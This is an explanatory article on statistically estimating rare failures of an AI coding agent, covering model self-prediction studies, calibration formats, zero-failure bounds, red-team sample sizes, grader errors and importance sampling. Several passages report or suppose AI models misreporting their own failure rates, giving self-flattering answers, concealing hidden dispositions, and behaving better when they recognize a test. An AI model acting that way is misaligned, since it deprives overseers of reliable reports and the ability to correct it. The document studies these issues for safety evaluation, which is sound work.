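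Sampling a model's answers about a task is different from sampling what the agent does. If the company has the agent do the task 1,000 times and counts deletions, it estimates the elicitation probability, which Anthropic uses to forecast risk over many queries. To get a failure rate, the company would have to average this probability over the whole input distribution.

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) tested verbalized and sampled probabilities in a task where two agents saw different parts of a maze and exchanged short messages about where to go. A message could name one move, state a probability for each move, or give the share of repeated runs that chose each move. Raw verbalized probabilities were often no more useful than naming a move, but they became consistently more useful once the researchers corrected them against known outcomes. To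 correct a model's stated failure rates in the same way, a company needs some failures whose true rates it knows.

### Asking a model about itself

One way to estimate how often the agent deletes backups is to ask its own model, which might be in the best position to predict this. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this idea with nine behavioral evaluations on six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models, running each frontier model with and without reasoning. Each evaluation measured a model's rate of some behavior under many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition was an academic subject, and the rate was how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back. The models predicted their own rates, and the researchers correlated the predictions with the measured rates across conditions.

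| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Its own measured rates under other conditions | 0.19 |
| The same rates, shown to a different model | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
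| The exact test questions, average of what other models predicted about themselves | 0.35 |
| Average measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

When models were given only a description, their predictions about themselves were almost useless. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to pushback on any subject. Predictions improved when models saw the exact test questions, but they correlated almost as well with other models' behavior (0.25) as with the model's own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a general theory of how AI assistants behave and little knowledge of their own tendencies. Such tendencies do exist, since on some of the agentic evaluations nearly all of the reliable variation was specific to the individual model.

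Larger models did not clearly do better. The correlation between self-reports and behavior was only 0.02 higher for the frontier models than for the smaller ones, with an uncertainty range from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. The researchers also trained four models further on records of their own behavior. The models learned to predict that behavior, but the training also changed it, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training. Their predictions of other behaviors did not broadly improve.

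Models also gave flattering answers when asked about themselves. For harmful behaviors, models given only a description estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower than that of a capable AI agent. When they were given the exact test questions, the difference was 9 points. A company asking a model about the coding agent should therefore describe the agent's tasks in detail and ask how often "a capable AI agent" would delete a backup.

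The study can't show how well this would work for a rate of one in a million. Correlations measure whether a model can distinguish riskier situations from safer ones, and the researchers excluded cases in which behavior hardly varied between conditions. Some frontier models fell into this group on the agentic evaluations, and the company is asking about a model that almost never misbehaves.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, report a more hopeful result, that models' ratings of their own harmfulness tended to rise with their measured harmfulness. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, which made the models broadly harmful, then trained them on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect. At each stage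 they measured how harmful the models' responses were and asked the models to rate themselves, for example as good or evil. Across 15 versions, the rank correlation between self-ratings and measured harmfulness was 0.79.

Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of a model that differed dramatically, while Blandfort and Pawar asked models to tell one situation from another. A model could correctly report that training had made it generally harmful and still be unable to predict which tasks would lead to harmful behavior. Some of the February result may also not reflect self-knowledge, because a model that has learned to give wrong answers to trivia might give a wrong answer about itself too, and so call itself evil. This can't explain the whole result, because the models trained on insecure code also rated themselves as more harmful than the originals did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ratings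 were 0.36 for the insecure-code models, 0.62 for the trivia models and about 0.04 for the originals.

The self-ratings were also too optimistic after the repair. In the trivia models, measured harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43, while self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. Neither measure is a failure rate, and measured harmfulness counted only the worst of ten responses to each of 320 provocative prompts. A company could reasonably ask each new version of its agent to rate itself and investigate if the rating gets worse, but it shouldn't take a better rating as proof that the problem is gone.

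Models also overestimate their competence. In Barkan, Black and Sourbut's (2025) *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, every model overestimated how many of 1,140 programming tasks it would solve, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. In another experiment, models received a series of paid contracts that they had a 50% chance of being able to fulfill. Even after seeing their own failures, they predicted a success rate above 50% on average. On longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old, and later ones may do better. Even if they do, a company can't subtract a stated chance of success from 100% to get a rate of backup deletions, because an agent can fail at a task without deleting a backup, or fix the login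 problem and delete a backup on the way.

### Words, whole numbers and the bottom of the scale

Models broadly agree with people about what probability words mean. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 probability expressions into whole numbers from 0 to 100. The models ranked them in the same order as people do, but gave most of them higher values. "Possible" averaged about 51, compared with 37 in human studies. When models turned numbers into words and back again, most were consistent, but a few did no better than chance.

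In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, most of them small, sets of probabilities from a simulated forecasting system and had them choose a phrase for each set, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models generally repeated their choices when the input was the same, but across inputs their phrases did not reliably follow the size of the probability. The lowest probabilities were centered on 5%, so the study can't show what probability "exceptionally unlikely" corresponds to when a model uses it to describe a backup deletion.

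Models also use very few distinct numbers when they rate their confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked models to answer exam-style questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. For each of the six main models, three values made up 78% to 92% of the ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 on 68% of questions, but got only 79% of those right. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better for every model. However, it would be a poor choice for rare failures, because its smallest step is 5%, or 5 million deletions a year in the coding-agent example.

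Correcting stated confidence afterward has limits as well. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, studied eleven small models whose median confidence was between 80% and 100% on every test, even though their accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Using 200 questions with known answers, Shen could bring the stated figures close to the true accuracy on average. But a correction that keeps the figures in the same order can't help a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Shen also used the 200 questions to look for confidence levels above which a model's error rate was reliably below a chosen limit. No model had such a level for a limit of 10%, and 200 examples would provide almost no information about a rate of one in a million.

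When asked about a rare event, a model may answer zero or give an estimate that is too high. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) asked models for the probability of everyday claims and found that single answers clustered at the ends of the scale. Asking for five estimates with weights reduced the share of extreme answers by 6.5 to 39 percentage points, but the answers then usually changed less in response to new evidence. If the company tries this, it should keep all five estimates, because the weighted mean depends heavily on the highest one, as it did with the five experts.

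In forecasting, models have erred the other way. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that models rarely gave extreme probabilities, even when they could see prediction market odds close to 0% or 100%. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes models as fairly well calibrated for events below 10%, but it groups all of those events together. For the coding agent, 0% means no deletions and 1% means a million a year, and both answers would fall in that group.

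Telling a model how to reason about a forecast has had little effect. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared 38 prompts on 100 questions, using four models from 2024. A prompt that encouraged reasoning in frequencies gave the largest improvement, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, and a prompt that encouraged Bayesian reasoning made forecasts worse. The prompts varied the instructions for reasoning but not the scale for answers, and the accuracy measure gives nearly the same score to an answer of 1 in 1,000 as to an answer of 1 in a million.

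*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) is the study closest to the extinction survey described earlier. Kauk asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, as a decimal between 0 and 1 with any number of decimal places. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. AI researchers who had answered the same question gave a median of 5%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%.

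The models' agreement is not like agreement among 241 independent experts. Models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of the explanations, and Kauk thinks the models probably echo what people have written. Nobody knows whether their median would stay the same in another format, but the public's median in the extinction survey fell sharply when the format and the reference events changed.

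Almost none of this evidence covers rates below 1%. Several of the studies accepted only whole numbers, and the models in Kauk's study could have given tiny probabilities but rarely did. As of December 2026, no experiment seems to have compared percentages with odds, log-odds or 1-in-X answers from language models, so a company that wants to know whether the format matters will have to test it.

### A format test for models

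The test needs a few behaviors whose rates the company already knows, so it uses three from the logs in the previous section: editing a file outside the task, overwriting a colleague's changes and publishing a password. The fourth behavior, backup deletion, has an unknown rate. Each prompt defines the agent, the task and the failure as in the question at the end of the first section, and specifies one of four answer formats.

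> What is the probability that a task will fail?
>
> - **Percentage:** Answer as a percentage, with as many decimal places as you need.
> - **1 in X:** Complete the phrase "1 in ___".
> - **Odds:** Give the odds in favor of failure as "1 to ___".
> - **Log-odds:** Give the base-10 logarithm of the odds in favor of failure.

A model whose estimate is four in a million should give 0.0004%, 1 in 250,000, odds of 1 to 249,999, and a base-10 logarithm of about −5.4. The prompts contain no sample answers because those could anchor the model's estimates.

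Every question should go into a new conversation, so that the model can't copy an earlier answer. Each question also needs several wordings, such as "How likely is it that..." and "Estimate the probability that...", and several runs of each wording. In Kauk's study, a single run had a reliability of 0.54, where 1 would mean that answers varied only because of differences between models and settings. Averaging five runs raised the reliability to 0.85. With four behaviors, four formats, three wordings and five runs, the test takes 240 questions per model.

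Software then converts all the answers to base-10 log-odds. If the median for one format is 1 lower than the others, that format lowers the answers by a factor of ten. If the answers vary as much between wordings as between formats, the model has no stable estimate. Close agreement between formats would be weaker evidence of a good estimate than it seems, because a model that reasons before answering may pick a percentage every time and convert it to the requested format. The answers would then agree even if the percentage was wrong.

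The company can also check whether the model's answers are consistent. One way is to ask for the probability of a failure in one task and, in a separate conversation, for the expected number of tasks with a failure out of a million. If the model answers "0.0001%" to the first question and "50" to the second, the second answer implies a probability 50 times as high as the first.

The second check compares a whole with its parts. The company asks for the probability that the agent deletes a backup for any reason. It then asks separately for the probabilities that the agent does so mainly to fix a credential mismatch, mainly to free up disk space, and mainly for some other reason. These three probabilities should add up to the first. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models often broke such rules in the same ways people do. *Beyond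 Calibration* (2026) tested two systems, and both gave "A or B" a lower probability than the sum of their answers for A and B, by 14 and 4 percentage points on average.

Some current models do much better on a related check. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the probability of an event and for the probabilities needed to calculate it, such as the probability of each possible fault in a machine and the probability of the event given each fault. The odds from the direct and calculated answers typically differed by about 8% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 13% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 45% for Claude Haiku 5.5. In every model, larger gaps between the two answers tended to go with larger errors. This makes the gap a useful warning sign when nobody knows the true rate, but Potash used only events with probabilities between 10% and 90%.

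A coherent set of answers can still be far too high or too low, so the known rates matter most. Suppose a model gives these median answers.

| Behavior | Rate in the logs | Model's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a file outside its task | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 | 2 times too high |
| Overwrites a colleague's changes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times too high |
| Publishes a password | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 10,000 | 200 times too high |
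| Deletes a backup | unknown | 1 in 5,000 | unknown |

The model ranks the behaviors correctly, but its estimates span too narrow a range, as people's 1-in-X answers did for the dots. Its answer for backups, 1 in 5,000, would mean 20,000 deletions a year. On a logarithmic scale, that answer is 70% of the way from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The point 70% of the way between the true rates matching those two answers is about 1 in 400,000, which would mean 250 deletions a year. This correction is rough because it is based on three behaviors, and it assumes that the model misjudges deletions in the same way as the others, but it is better than using the raw answer.

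Published rates can serve as extra test cases. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 produced 63.4 cases of harassment and 32.1 cases of emotional reliance per 100,000 responses in actual use, or about 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 3,100. A newer model's training data may include these figures, so the company's private logs are a better test.

### When a model has reason to misreport

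A model that expects its answer to affect whether the company deploys or retrains it may have a reason to understate its failures. Blandfort and Pawar tried changing the incentives in their questions, but couldn't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. The bias they found in the models' favor could come from either, or from training that rewards models for sounding harmless.

This matters most for a credence about a hidden disposition. The developer in the first section gives a credence of one in a million that its agent learned to delete backups during migrations. Suppose an agent with this disposition would admit it 10% of the time, and an agent without it would wrongly claim to have it 0.1% of the time. An admission then multiplies the odds by 100 and raises the credence to about 1 in 10,000, so the developer should investigate it. A denial should give the developer little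 reassurance, because it only lowers the credence to about 0.9 in a million, since the agent would probably deny the disposition either way.

The test with known rates doesn't solve this problem, because a model could answer honestly about stray file edits and still conceal that it deletes backups. Asking an unrelated model removes the most obvious motive for lying, but that model can judge the agent only from general knowledge and the logs and test results the company shows it.

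## What failure-free tests can show

An estimate from a language model or an expert can be checked only against recorded failures, and the company has never seen its coding agent delete a backup. Suppose the company now tries direct sampling by running the agent on 10,000 tasks drawn at random from last month's, and the agent deletes none of the backups.

As before, n independent tasks with a failure rate of p all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which this probability is exactly 5%:

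(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. If the failure rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

| Clean tasks | Upper bound on the failure rate | Deletions a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 34 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
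| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |

So 10,000 clean tasks are compatible with 30,000 deletions a year, and lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million clean tasks. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in n cases that the risk could still be as high as 3/n. They credit this rule to Hanley and recommend it for n above 30.

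The 3 in the 3/n bound depends on the confidence level, and at 99% confidence it becomes 4.6. Some papers use a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% for each end, so their bound after a test with no failures is about 3.7/n.

### When a few tasks fail

The Clopper-Pearson method extends the calculation to tests with failures. If k of the n tasks fail, the upper bound is the rate p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is 5%:

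Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i tasks fail. When k = 0, only the first term remains, and the equation reduces to the one above.

| Failures | Upper bound after 10,000 tasks | Tasks needed for a bound of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 in 10,000 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 in 10,000 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 in 10,000 | 6.3 million |
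| 5 | 10.5 in 10,000 | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 17.0 in 10,000 | 17.0 million |

The company should choose the number of tasks before it starts. Suppose it plans 3 million, sees one deletion, and extends the test to 4.7 million in the hope of seeing no more. With the option to extend, an agent with a true rate of one in a million would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The company also cannot fix the cause of a deletion and then drop that failure from the count, because the fix may have introduced a new fault. Strictly, it has to restart the count with the repaired agent.

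### What the 95% refers to

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common errors, explains that the 95% in a 95% bound describes how often the method gives a correct interval over many studies, provided that its assumptions hold. It is therefore a mistake to read a 95% bound of 3 in 10,000 as a 95% chance that the true rate is lower. Even people with long experience commonly make this mistake, according to a systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*.

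Suppose every version of the agent the company builds has a failure rate of 1 in 3,000. About 3.6% of versions will get through 10,000 tasks without a deletion, and the company will announce a bound of about 1 in 3,300 for each. The bound is wrong in only 3.6% of tests, but those include every test without a deletion. To turn a clean result into a probability that the rate is below some level, the company also needs a prior, which describes what it believed about the rate before the test.

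The bound is not a best estimate either. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper 95% bounds in later calculations to be conservative may backfire. Suppose the agent would replace an older tool known to delete backups in 1 task in 10,000. If the company treats the agent's bound as its rate, the agent will seem to delete backups three times as often as the tool, although it has not deleted any. It would have looked even worse if it had been tested on fewer tasks, because the bound would have been higher.

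### The limits that software engineers found

Aviation engineers ran into this arithmetic decades ago, because critical systems on civil aircraft must have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a failure-free test should tell someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ clean hours, they found, the probability of at least t more is

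t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So software that passes a test of any length without failing has a 50% chance of lasting that long again. It would need to run for a billion hours without failing to have a 50% chance of surviving another billion. If the coding agent completed 3 million tasks without a deletion, it would have only a 3% chance of getting through a year of 100 million tasks without one.

A tester who already has good reason to trust the software can claim more, but most of the confidence then comes from that earlier trust. Littlewood and Strigini describe a tester who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. That tester essentially has to believe the software meets the target before testing it. A developer's track record is a weak basis for such a belief. If n earlier products all met the target and nothing else is known, the probability that the next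 one will is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of missing the target is still 1 in 12.

Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testing would take 1.1 million years on average to produce one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

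They also considered having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for another. The company would also be wrong to assume independence by multiplying the agent's failure rate by the overall share of deletions that a monitoring model misses, because a task that makes the agent fail may also make the monitor fail.

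The arithmetic and the warning about independence also apply to language models. The premise that changes most is time, because a company can run thousands of agents at once, while an aircraft's control software has to run at the speed of the aircraft. Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. For a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test, their million years of testing would shrink to 16 days. If a test task costs 10 cents, 3 million tasks cost $300,000, and customers run that many in 11 days. Establishing a bound of one in a billion would still cost $300 million.

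In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that faster and cheaper computers have made much larger tests feasible. They add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether engineers can trust the test setup and the "oracle", which decides whether a run failed. They also reject the common belief that they had set a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 on what anyone can demonstrate.

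Another premise is that the system stays the same, which may be harder to satisfy for language models than for ordinary software. A programmer can often limit a repair to a few lines of code, but retraining a model to fix one problem can change its behavior in unrelated situations. Tasks that version 3.0 completed without failure are therefore only indirect evidence about version 3.1.

### How much evidence a release decision needs

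The company needs more than a bound to decide whether to release the agent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) calculates a sample size from the consequences of a wrong decision. (Red-teaming means trying to provoke a system into harmful behavior.) It compares the claim that the harm rate is an unacceptable value p with the claim that it is an acceptable value, here half of p.

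Let L be the cost of releasing an unacceptable model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if the odds that it is unacceptable are at most 1/L. Since a test result multiplies the prior odds by its likelihood ratio, that ratio must be no higher than

τ = 1 / (L × prior odds)

After n clean trials, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n. If a bad release does 100 times as much harm as a needless delay and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01. Solving for n then gives the middle column below. The last row extends Kaur's formula to one in a million.

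| Unacceptable harm rate | Clean trials needed for τ = 0.01 | Clean trials needed for a 95% bound at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | 9.2 million | 3.0 million |

The required number of trials depends far more on the harm rate than on the relative losses from a bad release and a delay, because it rises in proportion to 1/p but only with the logarithm of the loss ratio L. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, raising L from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the requirement, from about 92,000 trials to about 184,000. With L at 100, prior odds of 1 to 9 that the model is unacceptable would roughly halve the 92,000, to 48,000. With prior odds of 1 to 100, τ is 1 and the rule permits release without any test, so anyone who uses this method has to defend the prior odds as carefully as the test.

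Requiring a clean result at these sample sizes would also have a drawback, because almost all acceptable models would fail. A model with an acceptable rate of 1 in 20,000 would average 4.6 failures in 92,097 trials and would have none only 1% of the time. A model with the unacceptable rate would have none 0.01% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence for the acceptable rate over the unacceptable one. A practical test would have to allow some failures and use more trials, or the company would have to aim for a rate far below half the unacceptable one. If "acceptable" meant a rate of practically zero, 46,000 clean trials would be enough.

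The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Suites of this size can support useful claims about harms that occur once in 100 uses but not about much rarer ones. On a suite of 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure only if the unacceptable rate is above about 1 in 750.

A red team that can distinguish acceptable models from unacceptable ones needs far fewer trials than testing with ordinary prompts. A hundred attempts by one expert, each building on the last, count as a single trial. Suppose a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unacceptable by nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, one failure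 lowers the odds by only a third. Kaur therefore asks developers to try the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability, and to estimate how often it succeeds against acceptable models.

### Agents that act in many steps

Some harms require an agent to pass several milestones in order. To delete a well-protected backup, for instance, it might have to find a password, log in to the storage service, turn off the deletion delay and delete the files. Testers often start the agent at each milestone separately, because it would almost never complete the whole sequence by itself.

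In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) used a published record in which two Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. In October, they calculated how many attempts an agent could make while its chance of completing the task stayed at or below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. Each try at one milestone counts as an attempt.

| What happens after a failed attempt | Attempts covered |
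|---|---|
| The agent starts again from the first milestone | 169 by formula, 185 by a computer-assisted proof |
| The agent keeps the milestones it has passed | 10 |

Both answers are consistent with the same 40 clean runs. If the agent is equally good at every milestone, its success rate at each could be as high as 8.8%, since at that rate all 40 runs would still be clean about 2.5% of the time (0.912^40). An agent that starts over after a failure needs four successes in a row. The probability of that is 0.088^4, or about 6 in 100,000, from any given starting point, and 169 attempts contain 166 possible starting points, so the total risk is at most 1%. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, and its risk passes 1% at the eleventh attempt. Going from 10 to 20 attempts raises that agent's risk from about 0.8% to about 9%, while the risk for the agent that starts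 over is still only about 0.1%. An agent that saves passwords and notes between sessions is more like the one that keeps its progress.

The result depends on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which their method doesn't test. The assumption is that, whatever has happened before, the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than it was from the prepared starting point. This fails if the agent learns from its mistakes, or if some hidden condition, such as a leaked administrator password, makes every step easy at once. The calculation also excludes shortcuts past a milestone.

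### A lower bound for one prompt

The bounds described so far are upper bounds on the failure rate, and each has a small chance of being wrong. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response that is certain to hold, but only for a single prompt with fixed sampling settings.

One method treats all possible responses as a tree in which each branch is a possible next token. Multiplying the token probabilities along a path gives the exact probability of that response. A program searches the tree for harmful responses and adds up their probabilities. Unexplored branches can only increase the total, so the sum is always a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. The program uses patterns in the model's internal activations to direct its search toward harmful branches.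 If those patterns are a poor guide, the bound will be too low to be useful but still correct.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for the ingredients of an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling produced no harmful responses, so the probability of one could be anywhere from 0 to about 5%. The search proved that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million, which is still five orders of magnitude below the upper bound.

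The method can therefore prove that a model is capable of a harmful response and give a minimum probability for it, but it can't prove that a model is safe. The guarantee also applies only to the program's definition of harm, which in this experiment was any response containing at least one of three chemical names, whatever the context. Nazeri and colleagues leave analyzing whole distributions of prompts to future work. Agents would be harder to analyze because what happens next also depends on replies from servers, which the model's token probabilities don't cover.

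### Near-duplicate tasks

To reach 10,000 test tasks, the company might write 400 and generate 25 variants of each. If the agent handles one variant safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so they add less information than new tasks would. A standard correction divides the number of tasks by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of variants per task and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 10,000 tasks are then equivalent to about 2,900 independent tasks, and the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. If all variants of a task always have the same outcome, the test is equivalent to only 400 independent tasks and the bound is 1 in 134. Kaur calls this correction a rough approximation and recommends a statistical model that represents the groups directly.

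Clustering normally shows up as several failures in the same group, so a test with no failures can't show it directly. The company can instead check whether a more common misbehavior, such as editing files outside the task, is concentrated in a few groups. If it is, deletions may well be too.

Repeated sampling of one prompt creates the same problem. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. Testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

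### Tests unlike real use

The bound applies only to the kinds of tasks in the test. In the first section's example, the agent deletes backups only after a credential mismatch. If every login works in the test environment, the agent could pass a billion tasks there and still delete 100 backups a year in real use.

More generally, suppose that 1% of customers' tasks are of kinds that the test left out. The test places no limit on the failure rate in those tasks, so by itself it can't rule out a million deletions a year. Nobody would expect that many, but the reasons for that have to come from outside the test.

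Kaur compared two well-known test sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, by two measures of text similarity. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison can't show whether the test prompts resemble actual attacks.

The company can look for gaps by comparing its tests with its logs on features such as error messages, permissions and task length. It can also check whether a behavior with a known rate is as common in the tests as in the logs. In the logs, the agent edits a file outside its task in 1 task in 100. If it does so in only 1 test task in 500, something about the test makes the agent behave better than usual, and the bound on deletions probably doesn't hold in real use.

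### Agents that recognize a test

Such a gap may arise because the agent can tell when it is being tested. If it recognizes 90% of the test tasks and is careful in those, only 1,000 of the 10,000 tasks provide evidence about its normal behavior, and the bound rises to 3 in 1,000. If it recognizes all of them, even 3 million tasks without a failure show only that it behaves well in tests.

A larger test doesn't solve this. Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, that strategy limits how much all the results together can show. To check whether the agent recognized the test or the tasks were unrepresentative, the company could replay real tasks with their original files and error messages. If stray edits become as common as in the logs, the problem was the choice or presentation of the test tasks. If they remain rare, the agent may be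 reacting to some other sign of a test.

### Graders that make mistakes

A grader is the person or program that decides whether a task failed. If it catches 90% of deletions and reports none, the bound is about 3.3/n instead of 3/n. If it catches only half, the bound is 6/n. The company can measure the catch rate by planting deletions in test transcripts. If the grader catches all of 50 planted deletions, it could still be missing up to 6% of them, by the same zero-failure calculation. It could miss far more if real deletions differ from the planted ones, for example by happening in a storage service the grader never checks.

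False alarms cause more trouble when failures are very rare, as in the earlier monitoring example. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is one in a million, the company tests it on 3 million tasks, and the grader, like the monitor, catches 90% of deletions and wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000.

| | Expected number |
|---|---|
| Real deletions | 3 |
| Real deletions flagged | 2.7 |
| Harmless tasks flagged | 3,000 |
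| All flags | about 3,003 |

If the company counts every flag as a failure, it gets a rate of about 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times too high. It could subtract the 3,000 expected false alarms, but their number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 55. After 3,003 flags, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 35 in a million, or 3,500 deletions a year. The company would need about 3.3 billion tasks, or 33 years of customer use, for the expected number of real deletions flagged to equal the margin of error.

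Even that assumes the company knows the false-alarm rate exactly. If the true rate is 1.1 in 1,000, there will be 300 extra flags, which will look like 300 deletions after the subtraction.

It is better to check every flag against the storage records. At five minutes each, 3,003 flags take about 250 hours. Suppose the reviewers confirm three deletions. The Clopper-Pearson bound for three failures in 3 million tasks, adjusted for the 10% of deletions that the grader misses, is 2.9 in a million, or 290 deletions a year. That is about a twelfth of the bound from subtraction. The reviewers have to be accurate, since wrongly confirming one false alarm in 1,000 would double the count by adding about three deletions. But about six confirmed cases are few enough for several people to check each one.

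## Estimating rates too low to observe directly

In direct sampling, almost all runs are on tasks where failure was unlikely, so the company needs 3 million tasks without a failure to bound its coding agent's failure rate at one in a million. Importance sampling and splitting need fewer runs because they concentrate on situations where failures are more common, then adjust the estimate to account for this.

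### Importance sampling

Let x be one run of the agent, meaning a task together with everything the agent does in it. P(x) is the probability of that run in real use, and f(x) is 1 if the run is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The failure rate is the sum of P(x) × f(x) over all possible runs. Now let Q be an altered distribution in which failures are more common. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

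Σ P(x) × f(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is the average of f(x) × P(x) / Q(x) over runs drawn from Q. The company can therefore test on Q, weight each failure by P(x) / Q(x), and divide the total by the number of runs.

Suppose again that 1 task in 10,000 runs into a credential mismatch, and that the agent deletes backups in 1 of every 100 mismatches. The company builds a test of 10,000 tasks, half with a mismatch. The agent is the same in deployment and in the test, so a task's weight depends only on whether it has a mismatch.

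| Kind of task | Share in real use | Share in the test | Weight | Expected deletions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential mismatch | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 50 |
| Ordinary | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 1.9998 | 0 |

The estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one in a million. Direct sampling would take 50 million tasks to produce 50 deletions.

The estimate will be too low if Q leaves out a kind of failure. In an earlier example, the agent also deleted backups to free up disk space in 1 of every 500,000 tasks, which brought its failure rate to 3 in a million. If all 10,000 test tasks have a credential mismatch and none has a full disk, the test will produce about 100 deletions and an estimate of 1 in a million. The standard error will be only 10% of the estimate, even though the estimate is a third of the true rate.

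Including 5,000 ordinary tasks makes the estimate correct on average over many tests, but the company will run only one. Those 5,000 tasks have about a 1% chance of including a disk-space deletion. In the other 99% of tests, the estimate is still about one in a million. When a disk-space deletion occurs, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 2 in 10,000, which is nearly 70 times too high.

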